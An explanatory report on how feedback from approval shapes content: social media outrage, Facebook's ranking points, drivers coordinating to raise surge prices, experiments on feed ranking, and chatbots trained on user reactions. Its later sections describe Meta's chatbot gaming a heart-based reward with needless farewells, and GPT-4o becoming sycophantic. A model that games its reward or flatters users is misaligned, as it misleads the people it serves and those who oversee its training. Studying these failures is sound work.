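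The posts people read also affect what they post. In the first experiment, participants who had seen a mostly outraged feed chose an outraged tweet on their first turn by odds of about five to one, before receiving any likes. They also learned less from likes afterwards. Similarly, Twitter users in more ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage but responded less to approval. A ranking algorithm can therefore influence authors through what they read as well as through the approval they receive.

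In 2022, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues gave anonymous upvotes to randomly chosen new questions on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions (*Good Question!*, 2026). Among the 22,856 users in the final sample, an upvote raised the share who asked another question within four weeks from 27.1% to 28.8%, and the share who answered someone else's question from 16.3% to 18.4%. A second upvote had no additional effect.

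An upvote adds 10 points to a user's public reputation score, which was only 15 for the typical participant. It also moves the question up the rankings, where more people see it and may answer. Wachs and colleagues estimate that most of the effect on asking came directly from the upvote. A substantial part of the effect on answering came through the ranking, because people who had received help became more likely to help others. The effect on answering lasted at least twelve weeks, by which time the effect on asking had faded.

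The experiment measured whether people posted, but not whether they changed what they posted. On that question, Wachs and colleagues cite an experiment on Reddit in which awards led recipients to post more, and to post material similar to what had won. They also cite a study of Unsplash, a photography site, where contributors uploaded fewer pictures and left at higher rates after their photographs went into an AI training dataset. A company that uses people's contributions as training data can therefore end up receiving fewer of them.

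### Facebook's points for comments

In January 2018, Facebook changed how it ranked posts to promote "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the change should improve users' well-being and would probably reduce the time they spent on the site. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents, describes another motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and Facebook feared people would eventually leave.

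The company measured success with a points system:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the score according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before these adjustments, a post with 1,000 likes and nothing else would have scored 1,000, while a post with 100 likes and 40 significant comments would have scored 1,300. The score would have been the same whether the comments congratulated the author or were insults between commenters.

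According to a CNN Business report carried by the television station KVIA, Facebook surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and used the answers to adjust the weights. Respondents said that who they interacted with mattered more than the type of interaction. But the survey described how people interacted before the people writing posts had adapted to the new ranking. A comment may be a less reliable sign of a meaningful exchange once publishers start writing posts to provoke comments.

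Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook in the autumn of 2018 to complain that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". A BuzzFeed post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had received 16,000 comments, many criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while the company's posts on self-care and animals struggled. BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of the year, so Peretti had a commercial reason to complain, but Hagey and Horwitz report that Facebook's own researchers also found publishers and political parties turning towards outrage and sensationalism.

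An internal Facebook report from April 2019 described what European political parties had told the company. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from evenly split between positive and negative to 80% negative, and attributed this to the new algorithm. Parties in Spain said they tried not to attack opponents harshly, but that "you use what works". Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

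These statements come from people who might prefer to blame an algorithm for their own choices, and independent data only partly support them. A Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2021) includes an analysis of Polish parties' official pages by Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender. After 2018, negative posts were more likely to be shared widely, as the parties had said. But Civic Platform, one of the two main parties, seems to have become more negative in 2015, when it lost elections, and its rival Law and Justice became more positive after 2018. The unnamed party may have been a different one, and the analysis did not cover unofficial pages, where much negative campaigning took place.

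It would be hard to measure how far the ranking change caused parties to alter their posts, because politics was changing at the same time. In Spain, for instance, insults and threats on public political pages rose by 43% in the 15 months after clashes over Catalan separatism in 2017, and the clashes might explain the rise. Experiments that randomly change individual users' feeds can't easily settle the question either, because a party writes for its whole audience.

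Facebook's ranking gave extra weight to posts that people were likely to comment on or share further down a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that reducing this weight for civic and health content limited the spread of false information, and Facebook made the change for those categories in spring 2020. When staff proposed extending it, Zuckerberg was open to testing but, according to an internal memo, would not launch it if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions, the measure that the change was meant to correct.

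*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook had counted emoji reactions five times as much as likes since 2017, before the wider overhaul. The company also gradually reduced the weight of the angry reaction and set it to zero by October 2020, according to Stars and Stripes. Angry comments could still count, and a social media manager for Confederation, a far-right Polish party whose emotional posts did well, said his party had not noticed much effect.

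In response to the Journal, Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, and said some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people will exploit any optimisation to some extent and that a team at Facebook worked to limit this. Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, accused the newspaper of deliberately mischaracterising the company's work and attributing false motives to its leaders. Stone's point about polarisation is reasonable, but he was answering a broader charge than the one in the documents. Parties could have changed their posts in response to the ranking even if it had little effect on polarisation in their countries.

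Content creators can also adapt to a reward that may not exist. Shim and Jhaver (2025), in *The Pin of Shame*, interviewed creators who pin hostile comments to the top of their pages. Some do it partly because they believe that recommendation algorithms favour controversy, and they accept the distress of reading the abuse in the hope of reaching a larger audience. The interviews cannot show whether pinning actually increases their audience.

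### Drivers who switch off together

Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft raise fares when there are too few drivers for the number of customers. This *surge pricing* is control feedback because the system measures supply and demand, changes the fare, and measures how people respond. The higher fares are meant to bring more drivers onto the road, but drivers can also raise the fare by pretending to be unavailable.

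In 2019, a local television station reported that drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, were coordinating to raise fares. One driver explained that they knew when planes would land and switched off their apps together shortly before each arrival, as Youn (2019) reports in *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport*. They switched the apps back on once the fare had risen. Lyft said it could remove drivers who tampered with prices.

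Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, use a game with two drivers to explain when this pays. Suppose the normal fare is $10, the largest possible surge adds $10, and an average of 1.5 customers want a ride. If both drivers stay online, the fare is $10 and each has a 75% chance of a customer, worth $7.50 on average. If both go offline, the fare rises to $20, and they return to share the same customers at $15 each. If only one goes offline, the fare rises to $13.33. The driver who stayed online is certain of a customer, and the other has a 50% chance of one. One driver's average earnings are then:

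| | The other driver stays online | The other driver goes offline |
|---|---|---|
| Stay online | $7.50 | $13.33 |
| Go offline | $6.67 | $15.00 |

Each driver does best by copying the other, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other to go offline. But with 1.8 customers on average, going offline earns a driver more whatever the other does. The model assumes that drivers can return and accept a ride before the fare falls, and in this example customers accept any fare. If higher fares put customers off, going offline is riskier and raises earnings in fewer situations.

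Schröder and colleagues also examined fares from Reagan National. Late in the evening, they found repeated short price surges that did not match the number of passengers arriving by plane. Uber had capped the surge fee after the reports of manipulation, which made the surges all reach the same height but did not stop them. Several of 137 routes in 59 urban areas had similar patterns, including routes in Warsaw, Montreal and Chicago. Drivers' own accounts support the explanation that they caused the surges at Reagan National, but Schröder and colleagues accept that price patterns elsewhere do not prove that drivers caused the surges there.

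The tactic corrupts the signal because the system can't distinguish a driver who has gone home from one who is waiting in the car park. It can also make prices unstable. *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* (2022) describes a cycle in which the platform raises fares when drivers go offline, the drivers return together, and fares fall until they all go offline again. This happens without retraining, so people can exploit control feedback even when the policy never changes.

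Drivers need some idea of the pricing rule to do this. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026) notes that theoretical studies assume drivers know the rule and respond with perfect rationality, while studies of real drivers have not varied what the drivers are told. It also cites a theoretical result that a minimum price can remove the cycles, which would let a company discourage the tactic without keeping its pricing secret. The paper varies what drivers know, but it simulates them with language models, so the effect of disclosure on human drivers remains uncertain.

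## What have experiments on live social media feeds found?

Experiments that randomly assign people to different live feeds can test the effect of ranking more directly than simulations or political parties' own accounts can. Simulations depend on assumptions about how people respond, and the parties that blamed Facebook's 2018 ranking for their negative posts may have had other reasons for writing them.

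Most of these studies compare a platform's default ranking with a *reverse-chronological feed*, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. That feed still depends on which accounts the person chose to follow, but not on predictions of what they will click.

### What Twitter's ranking selected

In February 2023, 806 Twitter users in the United States installed a browser extension for the study *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed, mixed the two sets in random order, and asked the user about every tweet. Because everyone rated both sets, differences between people cannot explain the results.

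Twitter's ranking at the time relied on predictions of about ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting a tweet, replying to it or lingering on it for at least two minutes. The table shows how the tweets it selected differed from the chronological ones. Differences are in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much the ratings varied within the chronological feed.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
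|---|---|---|
| Author's anger | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader's wish to see similar tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The political tweets that the ranking selected were also more partisan and more hostile towards political opponents, both by 0.24 SD. They made readers feel worse about the other side (by 0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08 SD). The selected tweets as a whole also made readers a little happier (by 0.12 SD).

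### What people click and what they say they want

Economists call the preferences people show through their choices *revealed preferences* and the ones they report when asked *stated preferences*. Twitter's A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. But participants in Milli and colleagues' study preferred the political tweets in the chronological feed to those the ranking selected. For tweets overall, they slightly preferred the ranking's selections, so the gap between revealed and stated preferences was mainly in political tweets.

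Suppose a user has a 20% chance of replying to a tweet that insults her party and a 5% chance of replying to a friend's holiday photo. A feed rewarded for replies shows her the insult first. If asked, she might say she wants more photos and fewer insults. She replies to insults to correct them, but the reward counts those replies the same as friendly ones.

Stated preferences are not a perfect guide either. People may give answers that make them look thoughtful, and rating 20 tweets in a row is tiring.

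Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences by keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see more of, out of the roughly 20 they had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. However, almost all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and the feed did not significantly improve how people felt about either party compared with Twitter's.

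Many tweets tied for a place in the top ten. When Milli and colleagues broke these ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed contained much less hostility and did not tilt further towards the reader's own side. They had only 20 tweets to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to include. A platform could choose from a much larger pool.

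### Facebook and Instagram without their algorithms

Milli and colleagues measured people's reactions to single tweets, and those reactions might fade within minutes. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested whether ranking has lasting effects on attitudes. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* reports their experiment with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US election. From 24 September to 23 December, they gave randomly chosen, consenting users a reverse-chronological feed instead of the default.

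These users were less active on both platforms and spent substantially less time on them. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. But Guess and colleagues found no detectable effect on polarisation or other political attitudes. Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with Guess, describes similar results from two other experiments in the project. One reduced content from like-minded sources, and the other reduced reshared content.

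A year later, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had changed the default feed during the experiment. Around the election, the company introduced 63 emergency measures to limit misinformation about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these measures. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by around 24% after election day.

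The criticism matters most for Guess and colleagues' finding that untrustworthy content was 40.9% less common in the default feed than in the chronological one. If the chronological feed's level is set at 100, the default feed's is 59.1. If the emergency measures reduced such content by 24%, the default feed's level without them would have been 59.1 / 0.76, or about 78, which is still 22% below the chronological feed's. This estimate is rough because the two papers define untrustworthy content differently, the election came 40 days into a 90-day experiment, and a surge of election misinformation may have hidden some of the measures' effect. But it suggests that the emergency measures account for a large part, though not all, of the difference.

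Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that the results might have been different with another alternative to the default feed. That only partly answers the criticism, which is that the default itself changed. The change also makes the finding on attitudes harder to interpret. If the usual ranking does affect attitudes, an experiment that compared a chronological feed with an unusually clean default could have missed the effect, though the criticism does not show that there was one.

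Another experiment from the same project appeared in *Science Advances* in July 2026. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a misinformation researcher at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), describes it in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). For three months around the 2020 election, the researchers filtered the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 users, removing posts by sources that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading falsehoods. These users saw about 70% less content from such sources, but none of the ten outcomes measured changed on either platform, including belief in false claims and trust in the media.

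Rizoiu notes that the change was small. Facebook users viewed about 250 posts a day, and the researchers removed about three. Untrustworthy sources made up only 1.1% of what the median user saw. The heaviest consumers of these sources saw far more, and the researchers found no effect on them either, though that estimate was less precise. The experiment also had the altered baseline. Meta was already filtering the feed, so the researchers tested only a little extra filtering. The result is good evidence that this intervention did little, but weak evidence about larger changes to ranking.

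### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiments removed or reduced feed features for people who were already used to them. If the default feed had changed people's views or the accounts they followed, switching it off might not undo those changes. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, therefore tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

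Gauthier and colleagues' main sample was 4,965 US users of X in the summer of 2023. Before the study, 76% used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. Some participants therefore switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one, and others switched the opposite way. The researchers compared those who switched with people who had started on the same feed and stayed on it. About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. X had no part in the study.

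| Outcome, in SDs | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Of these figures, only the first four effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant. They are modest but visible in individual answers. For example, people who switched it on were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president. The changes seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents.

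Some participants also ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts from each of their feeds. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. News organisations supplied 11% of posts in the algorithmic feed and 27% in the chronological feed, while political activists supplied 27% and 22%. The algorithm raised the share of conservative posts from 14.6% to 17.1%, and the share of liberal posts, which were more common in both feeds, only from 32% to 33%.

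### Did new follows make the effect last?

Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back in a liberal direction. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to the accounts people follow. Among participants who began on the chronological feed and shared their account names, 11.7% of those who switched the algorithm on followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who kept it off. People who switched the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

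A new follow also affects the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues checked what people would have seen on that feed at the end of the study. Posts from conservative accounts made up 9 percentage points more of it for people who had switched the algorithm on than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5 points), but it shows that seven weeks of algorithmic ranking can change a person's chronological feed.

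The evidence that newly followed accounts explain the lasting change in opinions is weaker. No participant switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the effects of switching it on and switching it off were measured in different people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed before the study were slightly older, more educated and more likely to use X for hard news. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. The researchers also did not control whom people followed, so they cannot separate the effect of the new accounts on opinions from that of the other posts the algorithm showed.

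### Moving hostile posts down the feed

A switch to chronological ranking changes many things at once. On Facebook, it reduced uncivil content but increased untrustworthy content. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed only how much hostile political content people saw. The "affective polarization" in the title means hostility towards the opposing party.

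The experiment took place on X in the summer of 2024, with 1,256 participants who identified as Democrats or Republicans. A browser extension intercepted each person's algorithmic feed, and a language model scored the political posts for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of the eight features counted as hostile. They made up about a tenth of what people saw before the experiment began changing their feeds.

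After three days without changes, the extension altered the feeds for seven days. For one group, it moved hostile posts down, so participants saw 91% fewer of them than their control group. For another, it added hostile posts, so participants saw 23% more than their control group. Participants then rated the opposing party on a *feeling thermometer*, a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than their controls, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder.

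The preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) reports that reducing hostile posts lowered anger by 5 points out of 100 and sadness by almost 4, as measured by short surveys within the feed. These effects were no longer detectable in the survey after the experiment. About three-quarters of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

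The effects went in opposite directions in the two groups, which makes the result more convincing than either figure alone. It is still imprecise, because the confidence interval for the warmer group runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero. Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes to about three years of rising hostility between US parties, which makes two degrees out of 100 sound large. They measured attitudes only on the day after the experiment ended.

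The preprint reports no significant change in engagement. But according to ScienceBlog's account of the published version, people shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts, though they engaged slightly more often with the posts they saw. An operator that rewards total time or total likes would therefore rate the less hostile feed as worse.

### Five alternative rankings over six months

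In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of the browser-extension experiments, which covered Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. They randomly assigned 9,386 US desktop users to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives. Two alternatives moved up posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one also moved down insults and moral outrage. Another two replaced some political posts, one with posts that a language model predicted both parties would value and the other with posts that challenged stereotypes of the parties. The fifth added news from 95 credible sources.

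On average, the five alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they rated their own party less warmly. Two of the alternatives had statistically significant effects individually: the one that added news (0.044 SD) and the one that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones (0.042 SD).

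People's daily use fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. If X's default feed had successfully maximised time spent, outsiders should have found it hard to beat on that measure. X may not have been optimising for time spent on desktop computers, or it may have been doing so badly.

People reported slightly worse experiences on social media (by 0.038 SD), mostly because of the alternative rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. The ranking that added news reduced polarisation but worsened people's experience, and it did not detectably improve their knowledge of the news. An operator that scored this ranking on user satisfaction alone would reject it.

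These results call for caution because Stray and colleagues found significant effects on only three of the ten main outcomes they tested, and the effect on polarisation was barely significant. They found no significant change in empathy for opponents or support for political violence. However, the extension worked only on desktop computers, and most social media use happens on phones, so participants still saw their usual feeds much of the time, which may have weakened the effects.

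### Why do the results differ?

In all of the experiments, ranking changed what people saw, and in most it had some effect on how much they used the platform. The results for attitudes differed between experiments.

| Study | Change to the feed | Duration | Effect on feelings between parties | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Default to chronological | 3 months | None detected | Less time |
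| Gauthier and colleagues | Chronological to algorithmic | 7 weeks | None detected | More engagement |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithmic to chronological | 7 weeks | None detected | No significant change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party | Somewhat less time |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternatives | Up to 6 months | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees smaller | Less on Facebook and Reddit, more on X |

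The results disagree partly because the researchers changed different things. In both experiments that reduced hostility between parties, the researchers selected posts based on their content. A chronological feed orders posts by time regardless of content, so helpful and harmful changes may cancel out.

An experiment's findings also depend on which outcomes it measures. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm shifted opinions on current issues but not partisanship or hostility between parties. Measuring only feelings about parties would therefore have shown no political effect. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

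Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry they found could help explain why the Meta experiment found no effect, since its participants already followed accounts and had habits they had acquired under the default ranking. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by switching the algorithm on for people new to Facebook. X is also more political than most platforms, and its algorithm favoured conservative posts in 2023, so the effects found there may not apply to Facebook in 2020 or even to X today.

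None of these explanations requires large effects. The significant shifts in attitudes are mostly around a tenth of a standard deviation or less, or one to three degrees on a 100-degree scale. Effects this small are easy to miss in a noisy survey, but they could still matter across a whole electorate if they last.

### What a test on some users leaves out

Rizoiu writes that Facebook had 231 million adult US accounts at the time of the Meta project. The experiment on untrustworthy sources changed the feeds of about 8,000 people, or one account in 29,000. If these people were spread evenly, a page with 100,000 American followers would have had only three or four of them, and its owners would have had no reason to change what they posted.

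This can make an experiment underestimate the effect of ranking. Suppose authors would make 20% of their posts outraged if every feed were chronological, but 30% when most of their audience has an engagement-based feed. Suppose the ranking then raises the share that people see by another 10 percentage points. In an experiment, the algorithmic group sees 40% outraged posts and the chronological group sees 30%, because both read posts by authors who have adapted to the ranking. The measured difference is 10 points, but if the platform switched everyone to chronological feeds and authors eventually changed back, the share would fall by 20 points. How much authors adapt in reality is unknown, though Brady and colleagues' findings on approval for outrage suggest that they do.

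Milli and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their comparison. Users may have followed some of the accounts in their chronological feeds because the ranking recommended them, and the people writing the tweets may have learned what the ranking favoured.

The experiments also miss the effects of retraining, for a similar reason. A platform's ranking model learns from the clicks of all its users, and a few thousand people with different feeds barely affect it. The operator may update the model many times during an experiment, but rarely because of it. If the operator changed the reward for everyone, each new model would learn from clicks on feeds shaped by the new reward. The experiments therefore measure control feedback and some user adaptation, but very little behavioural feedback. The browser extension experiments may have captured slightly more behavioural feedback, since a platform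 that personalises feeds could have adjusted to each participant's responses to the rearranged posts.

Running an experiment for longer does not solve this. Stray and colleagues argue that six months was probably long enough for readers to settle into a new feed, because industry experience suggests that they adjust within about three. However, the people who write posts and the platform's model had almost nothing to adjust to. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarisation more, because less polarised users would share less divisive content and writers would post more constructively. But writers might also learn to produce hostile posts that a classifier rates as constructive.

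Models can simulate what happens when more people get the new feed, but they require assumptions that live experiments avoid. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates the effects of giving a chronological feed to different shares of users. In its model, engagement falls on average and spreads more evenly across the accounts that users already follow. But the modelled feed can only show users accounts they have retweeted before, so it cannot produce the new follows that Gauthier and colleagues found.

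A platform could get closer by randomly assigning whole countries or language communities to different rankings. Most of an author's audience would then see the same ranking, and the platform could train a separate model on each community's data. But there would be few communities to compare, and an election or scandal in one of them could easily outweigh effects as small as those measured so far.

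## What happens when chatbots are trained on user approval?

The live experiments on social media measured very little behavioural feedback. Chatbot developers have come closer to measuring it by training one version of a chatbot on users' reactions and another without them, then comparing the two in public use. Training can also change more in a chatbot than in a feed, because a chatbot writes its own replies, while a feed can only choose among other people's posts.

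### How a heart becomes a reward

Users of Meta AI, Meta's general-purpose chatbot, can press and hold a reply and choose a heart. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one of these "love" reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta turned these reactions into a reward.

A heart scores a reply that a user has already read, but training needs scores for replies that nobody has seen. Meta therefore used a *reward model*, a model trained to predict a human rating, whose prediction then serves as the reward. The process had three steps:

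1. Meta logged each reply with the conversation before it, and labelled it 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not.
2. Engineers trained the reward model on a million of these records to predict the chance of a heart.
3. The chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and training made the highest-scoring reply more likely.

The engineers raised the share of hearts in the training records from 0.1% to 10%, because at the natural rate a model could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart. A label of 0 is also weak evidence that the user disliked the reply, since most people never react to anything.

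Meta chose hearts over thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings partly because hearts correlated most strongly with whether new users were still active in their second week. This correlation does not show that earning more hearts would make people stay, because users who already like the chatbot may both return more often and give more hearts.

The reward model predicted hearts well. Given one reply that had received a heart and one that had not, it scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts in live tests. But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because people rarely react warmly to a refusal. Han and colleagues used a separate safety reward to counteract this.

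### What changed when hearts counted

The team trained three versions of the chatbot, all with a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward. Both rewards were based on annotators' judgements. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions, compared with weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
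| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The live test covered at least a million prompts for each version. From a starting rate of 0.1%, the increases raised the number of hearts per million replies from 1,000 to about 1,097 or 1,280. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller increase runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, and is probably too narrow because it treats every prompt as independent, although one person may send many prompts and react to several replies. The 28% increase is much less likely to be due to chance.

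Han and colleagues overstate their results when they write that the method maintained helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness score fell by 16% at the higher weight. The score comes from another reward model and has no natural unit, so it is hard to say how much worse the answers were. Safety violations rose by more than 10% at both weights, although the paper gives no margin of error for these figures.

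Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but their length barely changed. The reward seems to have mainly changed the chatbot's personality, which fits a reward model that detected warmth much better than accuracy.

### Needless farewells

Users often give a heart as they finish a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. A user might give a heart because the chatbot had solved a problem three messages earlier, but the data credited the farewell. The reward model then gave high scores to farewells, including some in conversations that had just begun.

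In one example, a user typed gibberish several times, and the version with the highest weight on hearts said goodbye each time. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only at a weight of 0.3, because they did not see repeated goodbyes at 0.1. But even at 0.1, the share of replies containing "bye" had nearly tripled.

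The short horizon probably contributed. Training scored each reply separately, so a farewell was not penalised for ending the conversation. Adding up hearts over the whole conversation would have accounted for the chances to earn more hearts that were lost through an early goodbye, but it would also have rewarded the chatbot for keeping people talking.

### Training characters to be engaging

Meta took a more indirect approach with its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model, developed with the stated goal of increasing engagement. The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared replies by how engaging they were. The team also built models to predict five kinds of user behaviour, but found the data noisy. It used only two of these models to select training examples: one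 predicted the chance that a user would continue within ten minutes, and the other the chance of a thumbs-up.

User behaviour still influenced the system through A/B tests. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users engaged with them. The engineers also switched to a training algorithm that had produced more engagement in a test. Selecting versions and algorithms this way works like the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, because it can favour versions that change users even if the reward for each reply does not encourage this.

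Version 12 shows what can happen when a chatbot is trained too hard to raise a predicted rating. On public conversations, the reward model scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, an unusually high win rate. On conversations from internal testing, the win rate was only 43.7%. In the live test, active users' engagement fell by 2.9%, and the new version used far more emojis. Nie and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had begun producing replies that the reward model could not score reliably, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

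Over the 15 versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, while the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%. Users may well prefer this. But a chatbot can become less preachy either by dropping pointless lectures or by no longer telling people they are wrong. None of the main measures Nie and colleagues list tracks sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

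### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The results of OpenAI's usual tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but no test in the release process measured it.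 OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' doubts and released the update.

By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's A/B tests were a weak check on this update because, like Cursor's test of Composer, they partly measured what training had just rewarded. The tests look at preferences between pairs of answers, how much people use the model, and thumbs ratings, and the update's training had rewarded thumbs-up ratings.

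OpenAI is confident about what it changed and what its tests found, but less certain about the cause. Its "early assessment" is that each change may have contributed, although each had looked beneficial individually. It believes that together they weakened the primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, more definitely attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither statement gives the weights of the rewards or describes retraining the model without the thumbs ratings, which would have been the most direct test of whether the ratings were responsible.

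An invented example shows why the explanation is plausible. Suppose the primary reward gives a frank reply 0.6 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.5 and 0.8. If the thumbs reward has 20% of the total weight, the frank reply scores higher, at 0.58 to 0.56. At 30%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.59 to 0.57. If two separate changes each moved 15% of the weight to rewards of this kind, neither would reverse the ranking alone, but together they would.

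After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers' impressions, improve its A/B tests and offer some early versions to volunteers. In its first statement, OpenAI had also said it was changing the reward to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily.

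### How much sycophancy comes from ratings?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training a chatbot on a reward model, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes it more sycophantic. In its idealised form, this training multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(βr), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the predicted reward, and β measures how strongly training favours replies with higher predicted rewards.

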